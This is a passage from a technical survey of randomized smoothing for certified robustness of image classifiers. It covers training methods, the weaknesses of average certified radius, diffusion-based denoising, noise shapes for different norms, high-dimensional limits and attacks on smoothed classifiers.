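The summary table at the front of their paper attributes the 19% certified accuracy at radius 2 to a classifier with σ = 0.5 and a clean accuracy of 57%. This must be a mistake, because 100,000 samples at σ = 0.5 cannot certify a radius above 1.91. The classifier that achieves 19% at radius 2 has a clean accuracy of only 44%.

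Certifying a radius r requires the leading class to win at least a fraction Φ(r/σ) of the vote. For a radius of 0.5, that is 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1. More noise lowers the share needed, but it also hides more of the image, so the correct class wins fewer votes. On ImageNet the loss of votes mattered more, and at every radius in the table the best σ was the smallest one that could reach that radius. More noise also lowers accuracy on clean images, because the system adds the same noise to every image, attacked or not.

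Smoothing reduces accuracy more for some classes than for others. In the earlier one-dimensional example, the base classifier returns −1 only between −0.613 and 0.613. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius at the centre of this interval is 0.38 at σ = 0.1, 0.54 at σ = 0.25 and 0.38 again at σ = 0.5. Above σ = 0.91, the smoothed classifier never returns −1.

*Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) analyses the same effect in higher dimensions, for a bounded region and for a cone. The certified radius first rises with σ, then falls to zero as the region vanishes, and a narrower cone vanishes at a lower σ. In the paper's experiments, the average radius also began to fall somewhere between σ = 0.5 and σ = 1. The geometry implies that a class whose region is narrow, or enclosed by another class, loses more images to smoothing than its neighbours. A developer has to measure certified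 accuracy for each class, because the shapes of these regions can't be seen in a large network and the overall figure can hide a class that has almost disappeared.

### Training for a more decisive vote

A network that has never seen noisy images usually classifies them badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise of level σ, a method called Gaussian augmentation. Let F(x + η) be the probability the network gives the correct class on a noisy copy, and let pA be that class's share of the vote. Then

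log pA ≈ log E[F(x + η)] ≥ E[log F(x + η)]

The approximation treats the softmax probability as if it were a vote, and the inequality is Jensen's. The right-hand side is the negative of the usual training loss on noisy images, so reducing that loss tends to raise pA. When Cohen and colleagues trained with one noise level and smoothed with another, certified accuracy fell, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

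Later methods change the loss to make the vote more decisive:

- SmoothAdv, which Salman and colleagues introduced in 2019, is adversarial training for the smoothed classifier. It looks for a perturbation that lowers the correct class's average score over many noisy copies, then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image.
- Consistency training penalises the network for giving different answers on different noisy copies. If F̄ is the average of its output probabilities over the noise, the penalty is λ·E[KL(F̄ ‖ F(x + η))] + μ·H(F̄), where λ and μ are weights. The first term is zero when every copy gets the same output. H is the entropy, which is lowest when the average puts all its probability on one class.
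- MACER maximises an estimate of the certified radius directly and needs no attack.
- SmoothMix adjusts the smoothed classifier's confidence, and CAT-RS uses different losses for images the network finds easy and hard under noise.

Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared these methods on CIFAR-10 with the same 110-layer network. These are their certified accuracies at σ = 0.5:

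| Training | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% | 0.562 |
| MACER | 64.7% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% | 0.680 |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% | 0.684 |
| Consistency | 64.1% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% | 0.716 |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% | 0.738 |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% | 0.757 |

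Because σ is the same throughout, each radius corresponds to a minimum pA, so the table also shows how training changed pA across the images. A radius of 1.5 needs a pA of about 99.87%. CAT-RS nearly tripled the share of images that reach this level, from 9.4% to 27.1%, but the share on which the correct class wins at all fell from 68.7% to 62.3%. The other methods also leave more images with a pA close to one and more with a pA close to zero. At all three noise levels that Sun and colleagues tested, plain Gaussian augmentation had the most images with a pA above any threshold from 0.5 to about 0.65.

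### Why the average certified radius misleads

The last column of that table gives the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test set. Images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong count as zero. Many researchers use ACR to rank training methods. Sun and colleagues found ten papers at leading conferences between 2020 and 2024 that claimed the best results with a customised model. Seven based the claim on ACR alone, without an improvement at every radius.

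They prove that a useless classifier can have an ACR as large as you like. Suppose there are K classes and the base classifier always returns the most common one. At least 1/K of the test images belong to that class. On each of them all N votes agree, so CERTIFY returns its largest possible radius, and therefore

ACR ≥ (σ/K) Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

As N grows, α^(1/N) approaches 1, so the right-hand side grows without limit. It exceeds any value M once N is larger than ln α / ln Φ(MK/σ).

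With ten classes, the constant classifier needs an unrealistic number of samples to overtake a trained network. At σ = 1 and the usual 100,000 samples, its average certified radius (ACR) on CIFAR-10 is 0.38. It would need about 150 million samples to overtake a network trained with Gaussian augmentation, which has an ACR of 0.53. But noise does not affect a constant classifier's output, so raising σ is a much easier way to increase its ACR. At σ = 2.5 and 100,000 samples, its ACR is 0.95, higher than that of any trained CIFAR-10 network in the study at σ up to 1.

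Sun and colleagues also give an example with two equally common classes at σ = 1. One classifier always returns the same class, and the other has a pA of 0.9 for the correct class on every image. Most people would prefer the second, which is right about every image, but with 50 samples the constant classifier has the higher ACR (0.565 against 0.544). It is behind with 100 samples (0.750 against 0.756) and ahead again with 200 or more (0.913 against 0.909 at 200).

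This happens because Φ⁻¹ is steep near 1. Raising pA from 0.99 to 0.999 on one image adds as much to the ACR as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on another, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing. To test whether this explains the progress in ACR, Sun and colleagues modified Gaussian augmentation in three ways that favour easy images. They dropped the hardest training images partway through, trained more often on images with large radii, and altered the noise to make it harder for the network. At σ = 0.5 this gave an ACR of 0.760, higher than any method in the table, but clean accuracy fell to 59.3%. They had dropped a fifth of the training images.

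Dropping the hard images probably did not cause the damage. On its own, that step left clean accuracy at 68.4%, about the same as with ordinary Gaussian augmentation, and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 to 49.5%. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that the gains at large radii are real. They recommend reporting either the best certified accuracy at each radius or the whole distribution of pA. With the distribution, a reader can calculate the certified accuracy for a different number of samples without running the network again.

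### Removing the noise before classifying

Another approach, *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), leaves an ordinary pretrained classifier unchanged and puts a denoiser, a network that removes noise from images, in front of it. The theorem treats the two together as the base classifier, so the certificate remains valid. A perfect denoiser would make pA equal to 1 wherever the classifier was right about the clean image. The 2020 denoiser was far from perfect, and the method certified 33% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5, fewer than Gaussian augmentation did. As *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out, developers also still had to train the denoiser.

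Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoiser with a public diffusion model. Such a model generates images by reversing a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise, so its training has already taught it to remove noise of many strengths. At step t of that process, a clean image x has become

√αₜ · x + √(1 − αₜ) · noise

where αₜ falls from nearly 1 towards 0. Smoothing uses x plus noise of level σ, without shrinking x. To match the two, Carlini and colleagues choose the step at which

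σ² = (1 − αₜ)/αₜ

and multiply the noisy image by √αₜ. The diffusion model's pixels run from −1 to 1, twice the usual range, so a σ of 0.5 on the usual scale becomes 1. The formula then gives αₜ = 0.5, and the noisy image shrinks to 71% of its original scale.

The denoiser runs only once on each noisy copy. Generating an image normally takes hundreds of steps, each of which removes some noise and adds a little back, but classifiers were more accurate on images denoised in a single step. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the denoiser has all the available information about the original image at the first step, and that the noise added in later steps can only destroy some of it.

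On ImageNet, the diffusion method certified 71.1% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 57% for the best earlier methods, and its clean accuracy was 82.8%. Some of the gain came from bigger models and more data. The denoiser had 552 million parameters and the classifier 305 million, and the training data went beyond the standard ImageNet set. On CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv with extra data had already certified 63.4% at radius 0.5. The diffusion method certified 63.0% with a ready-made denoiser and classifier, and 65.5% after fine-tuning. Even before fine-tuning, it had a clearer advantage in clean accuracy, with 88.1% against SmoothAdv's 80.1%.

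### The highest certified accuracies

The table lists the highest results in the comparisons by Carlini and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues. DRT and boosting both use an ensemble of networks as the base classifier. "Easy-image training" is the method Sun and colleagues built to exploit ACR.

| Benchmark | Radius | Certified | Clean | Method | σ | Samples | Extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
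| ImageNet | 0.5 | 71.1% | 82.8% | Diffusion denoising | 0.25 | 10,000 | Yes |
| ImageNet | 1 | 54.3% | 77.1% | Diffusion denoising | 0.5 | 10,000 | Yes |
| ImageNet | 1.5 | 39.8% | 49.8% | DRT | 1 | – | No |
| ImageNet | 2 | 30.4% | 49.8% | DRT | 1 | – | No |
| ImageNet | 3 | 23.4% | 49.8% | DRT | 1 | – | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 79.3% | 91.2% | Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 100,000 | Yes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 65.5% | 91.2% | Diffusion, fine-tuned | 0.25 | 100,000 | Yes |
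| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 52.4% | 71.6% | Boosting | – | – | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 39.8% | 56.1% | DRT | – | – | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 29.0% | 59.3% | Easy-image training | 0.5 | 100,000 | No |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 20.6% | 42.0% | Easy-image training | 1 | 100,000 | No |

Carlini and colleagues do not list a noise level for each result. Most of the values here follow from the clean accuracies and the largest radius that each σ allows. A dash marks a noise level or sample count that cannot be determined this way.

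"(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!" states that diffusion denoising beats every earlier method on ImageNet at radii up to 2, but its own table has DRT slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2. At radius 3, denoising certifies only 13.1%, probably because heavy noise leaves too little of the image for the denoiser to recover. The best classifiers at large radii also lose a lot of clean accuracy. The one that certifies 23.4% of ImageNet at radius 3 misclassifies half of the clean images.

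### Comparison with deterministic certificates

Deterministic methods calculate bounds from the network's weights, so their certificates avoid smoothing's 0.1% chance of error and need no extra passes through the network at prediction time. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues compared smoothing with three of these methods for ℓ2 perturbations at equal radii. The strongest of the three was a method by Wong and colleagues that trains a network to be easy to certify. Smoothing a 110-layer network gave higher certified accuracy than this method at every radius. When both methods used the same small network, smoothing still gave higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii.

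Cohen and colleagues attribute this to the rival method's training, which restricts the network so much that many of its weights become zero. Smoothing also beat the other two methods, one on CIFAR-10 and the other on photographs of house numbers, but it used larger networks than they did. Researchers have developed many deterministic methods since then, so the 2019 comparison is weak evidence about which approach would perform better on small images today.

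### Letting the noise level vary

The smoothing theorem assumes that the original and altered images receive noise with the same σ. The σ that gives the largest certified radius differs greatly from image to image, but choosing it separately for each one can break this assumption, because an attacker who changes the image may also change σ.

Suppose a system uses σ = 1 at a CIFAR-10 image x and σ = 0.25 at another image 0.1 away. Nearly all the noisy copies of x lie about 55 from x, and nearly all those of the second image lie about 14 from that image. The two sets hardly overlap, so a base classifier could return A on almost all of the first and B on almost all of the second. Applying the theorem at x with a pA of 0.999 would give a certified radius of 3.09, but a perturbation of 0.1 would change the label.

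Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, solve this by certifying the choice of σ as well:

1. A first smoothed classifier, whose "classes" are the permitted noise levels, chooses σ for the image. CERTIFY gives a radius R₁ within which that choice cannot change.
2. A second smoothed classifier labels the image using the chosen σ, and CERTIFY gives a radius R₂ for the label.
3. The certified radius is the smaller of R₁ and R₂.

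Within R₁ the system behaves exactly like an ordinary smoothed classifier with a fixed σ, so the original theorem applies there. Either certificate could be false, and the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum of their error rates. Each step therefore gets half of the usual α. This barely reduces the radius, which falls from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one of the paper's examples.

To train the first classifier, Sun, Mao and Vechev labelled each training image with the σ that gave it the largest certified radius, estimated from 100 noisy copies. They compared the result with fixed noise levels and with Multiscale, an earlier method that picks the largest σ able to certify the image. All four rows use diffusion denoising and 10,000 samples on ImageNet:

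| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed σ = 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed σ = 1 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The fixed-noise rows repeat the method of Carlini and colleagues, but their figures are lower than the originals (for example, 24.0% instead of 29.5% at radius 2). The two groups may have tested different images, but a gap this large is a reason not to read much into differences of a few points between papers.

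Dual smoothing beats Multiscale by 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points at the three middle radii, which the paper presents as relative gains of 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1%, but it is well behind at radius 2. The best fixed σ beats Dual smoothing at every radius in the table, even though Dual smoothing's classifier had extra fine-tuning. The same is true on CIFAR-10 when both methods use ready-made parts, and there Dual smoothing takes 22.6 seconds to certify an image, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ. Dual smoothing is therefore useful mainly when a single classifier must cover both small and large radii. If you know in advance which radius matters, a fixed σ chosen for that radius certifies more images in less time.

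## What happens to the certificate in other norms and in high dimension?

The certified radii so far are ℓ2 distances, but most of the earlier attacks and defences use an ℓ∞ budget. An ℓ2 certificate also protects against ℓ∞ changes, but for a given radius, it covers a smaller change per pixel as images get larger. A different kind of noise gives better certificates for ℓ1 but hardly helps for ℓ∞.

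### From an ℓ2 ball to an ℓ∞ cube

The changes that an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows form a cube around the image. The corners of the cube, where every coordinate has moved by ε, are furthest from the centre. Their ℓ2 distance from it is

√(ε² + ε² + … + ε²) = ε√d

where d is the number of coordinates. An ℓ2 ball of radius R contains the whole cube only if it reaches the corners, so the largest ℓ∞ budget it covers is R/√d.

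For CIFAR-10, d is 3,072 and √d is about 55.4, so covering changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value requires a radius of 1.74. The best certified accuracies in the previous section were 29.0% at radius 1.5 and 20.6% at radius 2. For a 224 × 224 ImageNet image, √d is 388, so a certified radius of 0.5 covers changes of only 0.33/255, a third of one intensity level. Covering one full level requires a radius of 1.52, and covering 4/255 requires 6.1. With 100,000 samples, the certified radius cannot exceed 3.81σ, so a radius of 6.1 requires a σ of at least 1.6, which is larger than the full pixel range of 0 to 1.

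The fast gradient sign method, a standard attack, moves an image to one of these corners, except for any pixels it has to clip.

The conversion works reasonably well for small images and small budgets. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, used it on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, which corresponds to an ℓ2 radius of 0.435. They trained the base classifier with a variant of adversarial training, smoothed it with σ = 0.12, and certified 62.6% of images with 78.8% clean accuracy. Salman and colleagues had certified 60.8% with smoothing, and the other five methods in the comparison certified between 45.9% and 54.0%. At this σ, the predicted class needs 99.986% of the vote to reach the required radius.

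### Noise that suits the norm

An ℓ2 certificate of radius R also covers every ℓ1 change smaller than R, with no division by √d, because a change is never longer in ℓ2 than in ℓ1. Other types of noise can give a larger certified ℓ1 radius. In *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) worked out which noise suits which norm.

Uniform noise gives the simplest proof. Smoothing then adds an independent number, drawn uniformly from −λ to λ, to each coordinate, so the noisy copies fill a cube with sides of length 2λ.

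1. A perturbation δ moves the cube. The old and new cubes overlap in a fraction (1 − |δ₁|/2λ) × … × (1 − |δd|/2λ) of their volume, as long as no coordinate moves by more than 2λ.
2. The part of the old cube outside the overlap is therefore at most a fraction (|δ₁| + … + |δd|)/2λ = ‖δ‖₁/2λ.
3. In the worst case, the base classifier returns class A on all of the part that the shift loses and on none of the part that it gains. The vote for A then falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/2λ.
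4. A keeps more than half the vote if ‖δ‖₁ < 2λ(pA − ½).

Yang and colleagues prove a general formula for independent noise whose density is proportional to e^(−φ) in each coordinate, where φ is convex and symmetric. The ℓ1 radius is F⁻¹(pA), where F(t) is the probability that the noise in one coordinate is at most t. This radius is tight given only pA. The formula covers uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise, the last of which has a density that falls exponentially on both sides of zero. With a standard deviation of 0.5 in each coordinate, it gives these ℓ1 radii:

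| pA | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.38 |
| 0.999 | 0.86 | 1.55 | 2.20 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius when the vote is fairly close, but its radius cannot exceed λ. When Yang and colleagues tuned the noise level for each radius, uniform noise did best in practice. At an ℓ1 radius of 1, they certified 49% of ImageNet images with uniform noise, compared with 40% for the earlier Laplace method. At a radius of 4, the figures were 25% and 14%. Stability training, which penalises differences between a network's outputs on clean and noisy images, raised the figure for uniform noise at radius 4 to 39%.

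A cube suits ℓ1 for a geometric reason. If noise is spread evenly over a convex shape of volume 1, a small shift reduces the shape's overlap with its original position by the length of the shift times the area of the shape's shadow in that direction. The best shape loses the least overlap under the worst permitted shift. An ℓ1 attacker does the most damage to the cube by moving along one axis, where its shadow is a face of area 1. In high dimension, a ball of the same volume has a shadow of area about 1.65 in every direction, so it loses more.

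The ball is better against an ℓ2 attacker. Its loss is still 1.65 per unit of shift, while the cube's loss is √d per unit of shift along its diagonal. An ℓ∞ attacker can move every coordinate by one unit, which is a shift of ℓ2 length √d. The loss is then 1.65√d for the ball and d for the cube, so even the ball's loss grows with the size of the image.

The best noise shape for ℓ∞ is a complicated polytope, a rhombus in two dimensions and a rhombic dodecahedron in three. Yang and colleagues call these shapes Wulff crystals, after a 1901 theory of crystal growth. The ℓ∞ crystal is hard to sample from, but a ball does almost as well, within a constant factor. Their optimality theorem applies only to images that the smoothed classifier barely gets right, but their experiments agree with it beyond those images. No alternative they tried beat Gaussian noise for ℓ2, and spherical noise beat cubical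 noise for ℓ∞.

### Limits that hold for many kinds of noise

Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would give similarly natural guarantees for other norms. Theorems from 2020 and 2021 largely rule this out for ℓp norms with p above 2, including ℓ∞. The main works are those of Blum and colleagues and Yang and colleagues, *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (2020), and *Completing the Picture* (2021) by Wu, Bojchevski and colleagues.

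| Work | Noise | Norms | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blum and colleagues | Any distribution, the same for every image | ℓp, p > 2 | Variance per pixel must grow as d^(1−2/p) |
| *Curse of Dimensionality* | Independent in each coordinate, for a large class of distributions | ℓp, p > 2 | Radius shrinks as 1/d^(1/2−1/p) |
| Yang and colleagues | Any distribution, which may vary between images | All ℓp, p ≥ 1 | Radius is at most of order 1 for p ≤ 2 and 1/d^(1/2−1/p) for p > 2 |
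| Wu and colleagues | Symmetric about the origin | ℓ2 | Radius scales as 1/√d |

For ℓ∞, 1/p is zero, so the radius shrinks as 1/√d. The last row is consistent with the Gaussian theorem, whose ℓ2 radius does not depend on d, if the limit is relative to the total length of the noise, which is about σ√d for Gaussian noise. Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, note that the same group also covered p above 2, for noise that is equally likely in every direction.

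A half-space is enough to show that, when d is large, no other independent noise with the same σ can do noticeably better than the converted Gaussian certificate. Let the base classifier return A when the sum of the coordinates is below some threshold. The noise in that sum has a standard deviation of σ√d, so for a given pA the threshold is a fixed multiple of σ√d away. An attacker who adds ε to every coordinate raises the sum by dε, and therefore crosses the threshold once ε reaches the same multiple of σ/√d. When d is large, the summed noise is nearly normal whatever the distribution of each value, so the multiple is close to Φ⁻¹(pA). The attacker therefore needs a budget of about σΦ⁻¹(pA)/√d, which is the budget that the converted Gaussian certificate covers.

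Blum and colleagues allow the noise in different pixels to be dependent. They ask for a guarantee that holds for every base classifier whenever the leading class is ahead by more than a gap γ (δ in their notation). The proof has three steps:

1. No permitted shift may change the probability of any set of noisy images by more than γ. Otherwise, a base classifier that used that set could lose a lead larger than γ.
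2. Along the direction of a shift of length s, no interval of width s may contain more than γ of the noise. If γ is 0.1, the noise has to extend over at least ten such widths.
3. At least d/2 of the directions towards the corners of the cube are at right angles to one another. In four dimensions, for example, (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1), (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1) are. A shift to a corner has a length of order ε√d, so the noise has to be that wide in all these directions at once.

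For ℓ∞, the average variance per pixel must be at least ε²d(1 − γ)/(800γ²). With ε = 8/255 and γ = 0.5, this requires a standard deviation of 0.09 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on ImageNet. To certify the same ε on ImageNet with a two-class vote of 75%, Gaussian noise would need a standard deviation of about 18. Blum and colleagues did not try to find the best constants, so their theorem shows how the noise must grow but is a poor guide to how much a particular image needs. Their statement that independent noise has to be heavy-tailed is misleading, because their appendix shows that Gaussian noise works if σ grows with √d.

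Yang and colleagues require two things of a smoothing scheme. First, for any base classifier, a class with somewhat more than half the vote must keep at least half of it everywhere within the radius. Second, for any two images at least 1 apart, some base classifier must get noticeably different votes on them. Nearby images must therefore have similar distributions of noisy copies, while distant images must have distinguishable ones. In the ℓ∞ norm, changing all d coordinates by 1 moves an image no further than changing one coordinate by 1. But the d corresponding changes to the distribution of noisy copies, taken in random directions, must add up to a change of order √d. A scheme can therefore meet both requirements only if its radius shrinks by a factor of order √d.

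The second condition is demanding for ℓ∞, although Yang and colleagues consider it very mild. Two images are 1 apart in ℓ∞ if they differ only in one colour value of one pixel, which is zero in one image and at full intensity in the other. An image classifier does not need to tell such images apart. The theorem as stated therefore does not rule out very wide noise that hides a change to any one pixel but leaves differences across many pixels visible.

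Letting σ vary between images does not avoid the problem. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (Súkeník, 2021) shows that σ can then change only slowly from one image to the next, and more slowly in higher dimension. The earlier example of this danger used noise levels of 1 and 0.25, but a difference of several percent is enough. This is because the length of Gaussian noise typically varies by only about 1.3% between draws on CIFAR-10 and 0.2% on ImageNet.

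### Do larger images tolerate more noise?

Blum and colleagues conclude that the necessary noise will eventually hide the useful information in an image. Cohen and colleagues had argued that larger images can tolerate more noise, because neighbouring pixels carry similar information. Averaging each 7 × 7 block of a 224 × 224 image gives a 32 × 32 image with one seventh of the noise. Noise of σ = 1.75 on the large image therefore leaves at least as much information as σ = 0.25 on the small one. For the same vote shares, the ℓ2 radius and √d are both seven times larger for the large image, so their ratio, the ℓ∞ budget that the certificate covers, would be the same for both sizes.

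This argument is compatible with the theorems, which establish how much noise is necessary but not how much an image can tolerate. An experiment by Blum and colleagues supports the argument. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 48 and 64 and raised σ from 0.12 to 0.18 and 0.24. The curves of certified accuracy against ℓ∞ radius were similar for all three sizes, although the largest images had twice as much noise per pixel as the smallest.

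But enlarged images contain no new detail, and the argument is much less accurate across real benchmarks. The best CIFAR-10 method in the previous section certified 65.5% of images at radius 0.5, so a sevenfold increase in radius would mean certifying about 65% at radius 3.5 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet result was 23.4%, at the smaller radius of 3. ImageNet is also a harder task, with 1,000 classes that often differ in fine detail, so image size is not the only reason for the shortfall.

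A designer can apply the same idea deliberately by shrinking the image before adding noise. An ℓ∞ change of ε to the large image moves each block's average by at most ε. If the system averages a 224 × 224 image down to 32 × 32 and certifies the result at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, the certificate covers ℓ∞ changes of up to 2.3/255 on the original image, compared with 0.33/255 for the same ℓ2 radius without shrinking. However, the classifier then receives only the small image. Blum and colleagues suggested reducing the dimension with principal component analysis or autoencoders, and Kumari and colleagues describe later work that uses this approach to prove better guarantees, assuming that real images lie near a surface of much lower dimension.

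Another option is to use more noise in some directions than in others. Anderson and colleagues describe asymmetric smoothing, which certifies stretched regions instead of balls. With a standard deviation of σᵢ in coordinate i, rescaling the coordinates turns the two-class Gaussian certificate into an ellipsoid:

Σᵢ δᵢ²/σᵢ² < Φ⁻¹(pA)²

When the noise level σᵢ varies by coordinate, the certificate allows a coordinate with σᵢ = 1 to move four times as far on its own as one with σᵢ = 0.25. This helps if the classifier stays accurate under heavy noise in some coordinates, but if the attack has the same limit in every coordinate, the certificate must still cover the corners of the cube, where all coordinates reach that limit at once.

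### Certificates that use more than the vote

The theorems above concern guarantees that hold for every base classifier with a given vote. A particular smoothed classifier may be robust to far larger perturbations than the guarantee covers. In the earlier one-dimensional example, no perturbation could change the answer, but the certified radius was 0.1. The limits therefore apply to certificates computed from class probabilities alone, and don't determine how robust the smoothed classifier is.

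Ettedgui and colleagues measure the difference between the usual certificate and a perfect one. The perfect certificate is the lowest vote that class A gets anywhere in the ball with the actual base classifier. The usual certificate is the lowest vote it could get there with any base classifier that produces the same vote at the centre. They prove that, for uniform noise on an ℓ2 ball, the difference can approach 100 percentage points as the dimension grows.

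Suppose the base classifier returns A everywhere, and the attacker shifts the image by a tenth of the ball's radius. In 3,072 dimensions, the old and new balls share only about 0.6% of their volume. The vote at the original image gives no information about points outside the old ball, so it guarantees A only about 0.6% of the vote after the shift, although A actually receives 100%. This extreme example does not apply to Gaussian noise, which reaches every point, so a vote of exactly 100% would certify an unlimited radius.

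There is some evidence that the gap matters for trained networks. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that the usual certificate cannot be optimal at an image where the vote for A rises as the ball of noise gets slightly larger. They tested three CIFAR-10 networks trained with uniform noise and found that the vote rose for nearly half of the correctly classified images. This result shows how common the gap is but doesn't measure its size.

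Ettedgui and colleagues propose tightening the certificate by probing the base classifier with additional noise distributions. The smoothed classifier still uses its original noise, so its accuracy does not change. If each probe covers one small cell of a grid, we can estimate from the votes how much of each cell belongs to class A, and the certificate approaches the perfect one as the cells shrink. But even two cells per coordinate would require about 10⁹²⁵ probes for CIFAR-10. The researchers show that prior knowledge of the decision boundary can reduce this number drastically.

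Other kinds of information have also taken a lot of computation to collect. Yang and colleagues report that a method using many statistics of the base classifier took 100 times longer than methods using only pA. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, found that adding the gradient of the vote required many samples and gave a relatively small improvement.

Double sampling measures pA and also how often the base classifier returns A under a second noise distribution. It then certifies the largest radius that is safe for every base classifier matching both measurements. The second distribution contains only noise of length at most T. If the base classifier returns A with probability 1 under this distribution, it returns A almost everywhere within T of the image.

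This is useful only if most noisy copies stay within T after an attack. In high dimension, a perturbation a tenth as long as the noise is nearly at right angles to most noise samples, so it moves a typical copy only 0.5% further from the original image. But the length of ordinary Gaussian noise on an ImageNet image varies so little that even this small shift could move almost every copy from just inside T to just outside. Li and colleagues therefore smooth with noise from a generalised Gaussian. The length of this noise varies by 13% or more in their theorem, so the same perturbation hardly changes the share of copies inside T.

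Li and colleagues prove that in sufficiently high dimension the ℓ2 radius is then at least 0.02σ√d. The corresponding ℓ∞ budget is 0.02σ, or about 2.6/255 at σ = 0.5, and does not shrink as images grow. The theorem assumes that the base classifier makes no errors on noise shorter than T, apart from a set of probability zero. Sampling can show that such errors are rare but not that they are absent. The certificates do not rely on this assumption, because the method computes them from the measured votes and allows for sampling error. Li and colleagues report larger radii than the standard certificate on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, including with the usual 100,000 samples.

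The choice of probabilities also matters when a system discards some of the noisy copies, such as those the network classifies with low confidence. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) prove in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that class shares among the remaining copies can't guarantee any positive radius that holds for every filter. If a system keeps a tenth of the copies and the network assigns 90% of those to class A, then A's share of all the copies is only 9%, and the smoothing theorem applies to that 9%.

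In one of their examples, the shares among retained copies give a radius of 0.119, which is invalid because the decision boundary is only 0.1 away. Counting the discarded copies gives a valid radius of 0.041, and adding a proven bound on how widely the retained copies spread raises it to 0.095. Here too, information that the vote alone does not contain increases the certified radius, although these results do not concern the dimension limit.

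## How far is the certified radius from what attacks achieve?

Under an ℓ2 budget, a strong attack often succeeds with a perturbation no more than twice the certified radius. When Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier, they found adversarial examples within twice that radius for about half of the images they had certified. Weaker attacks have needed perturbations 30 times the certified radius, but this is mostly because they work poorly against a classifier that takes a vote over randomly perturbed copies of the input.

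### How to attack a vote

An image that fools the base classifier rarely fools the smoothed one, which votes over noisy copies far from the image. For example, in *Randomized Smoothing under Attack*, Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2022) moved an image to the decision boundary of an unsmoothed ResNet-50, then kept moving it in the same direction. The smoothed classifier changed its prediction only after a further ℓ2 distance of about 4.

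The attacker therefore has to lower the correct class's share of the vote. Individual votes have no useful gradient, so *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* replaces each vote with F(x′ + η), the probability that the network gives the correct class on one noisy copy. The attack then solves

maximise −log E[F(x′ + η)] such that ‖x′ − x‖₂ ≤ ε

by averaging F over m noisy copies, differentiating the result and taking a PGD step.

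Cohen and colleagues had used a similar objective with the logarithm inside the average, E[−log F(x′ + η)]. The position of the logarithm determines which copies the attack works on. With two classes, each copy pulls on the perturbation with a weight of 1 − F if the logarithm is inside and F(1 − F) if it is outside, apart from a factor common to all copies:

| F on the noisy copy | Weight, logarithm inside | Weight, logarithm outside |
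|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

Putting the logarithm inside gives two thirds of the weight to the copy that the network already gets wrong, where further progress cannot change the vote, whereas putting it outside gives 99% to the undecided copy.

The attack of Salman and colleagues also grew stronger as they added copies, up to about 128. With one copy per step, it did worse than ordinary PGD on the base classifier. An evaluation that averages over too few copies therefore overestimates accuracy under attack.

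Salman and colleagues also tried a method that needs no gradients from the network. It multiplies each noise vector by the score it produced, divides by σ² and averages the results. This estimate is correct on average, but the attack was weak, probably because the estimate varies too much. The slope limit behind the smoothing theorem supports this explanation. On a CIFAR-10 image with a vote near one half, it takes about 10,000 noisy copies to reduce the random error in the estimate to the size of the largest gradient the limit allows.

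### What the attacks found

Cohen and colleagues tested their certificates on an ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. For each correctly classified image with a certified radius R, they ran 20 steps of PGD, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each step. They found an adversarial example within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%.

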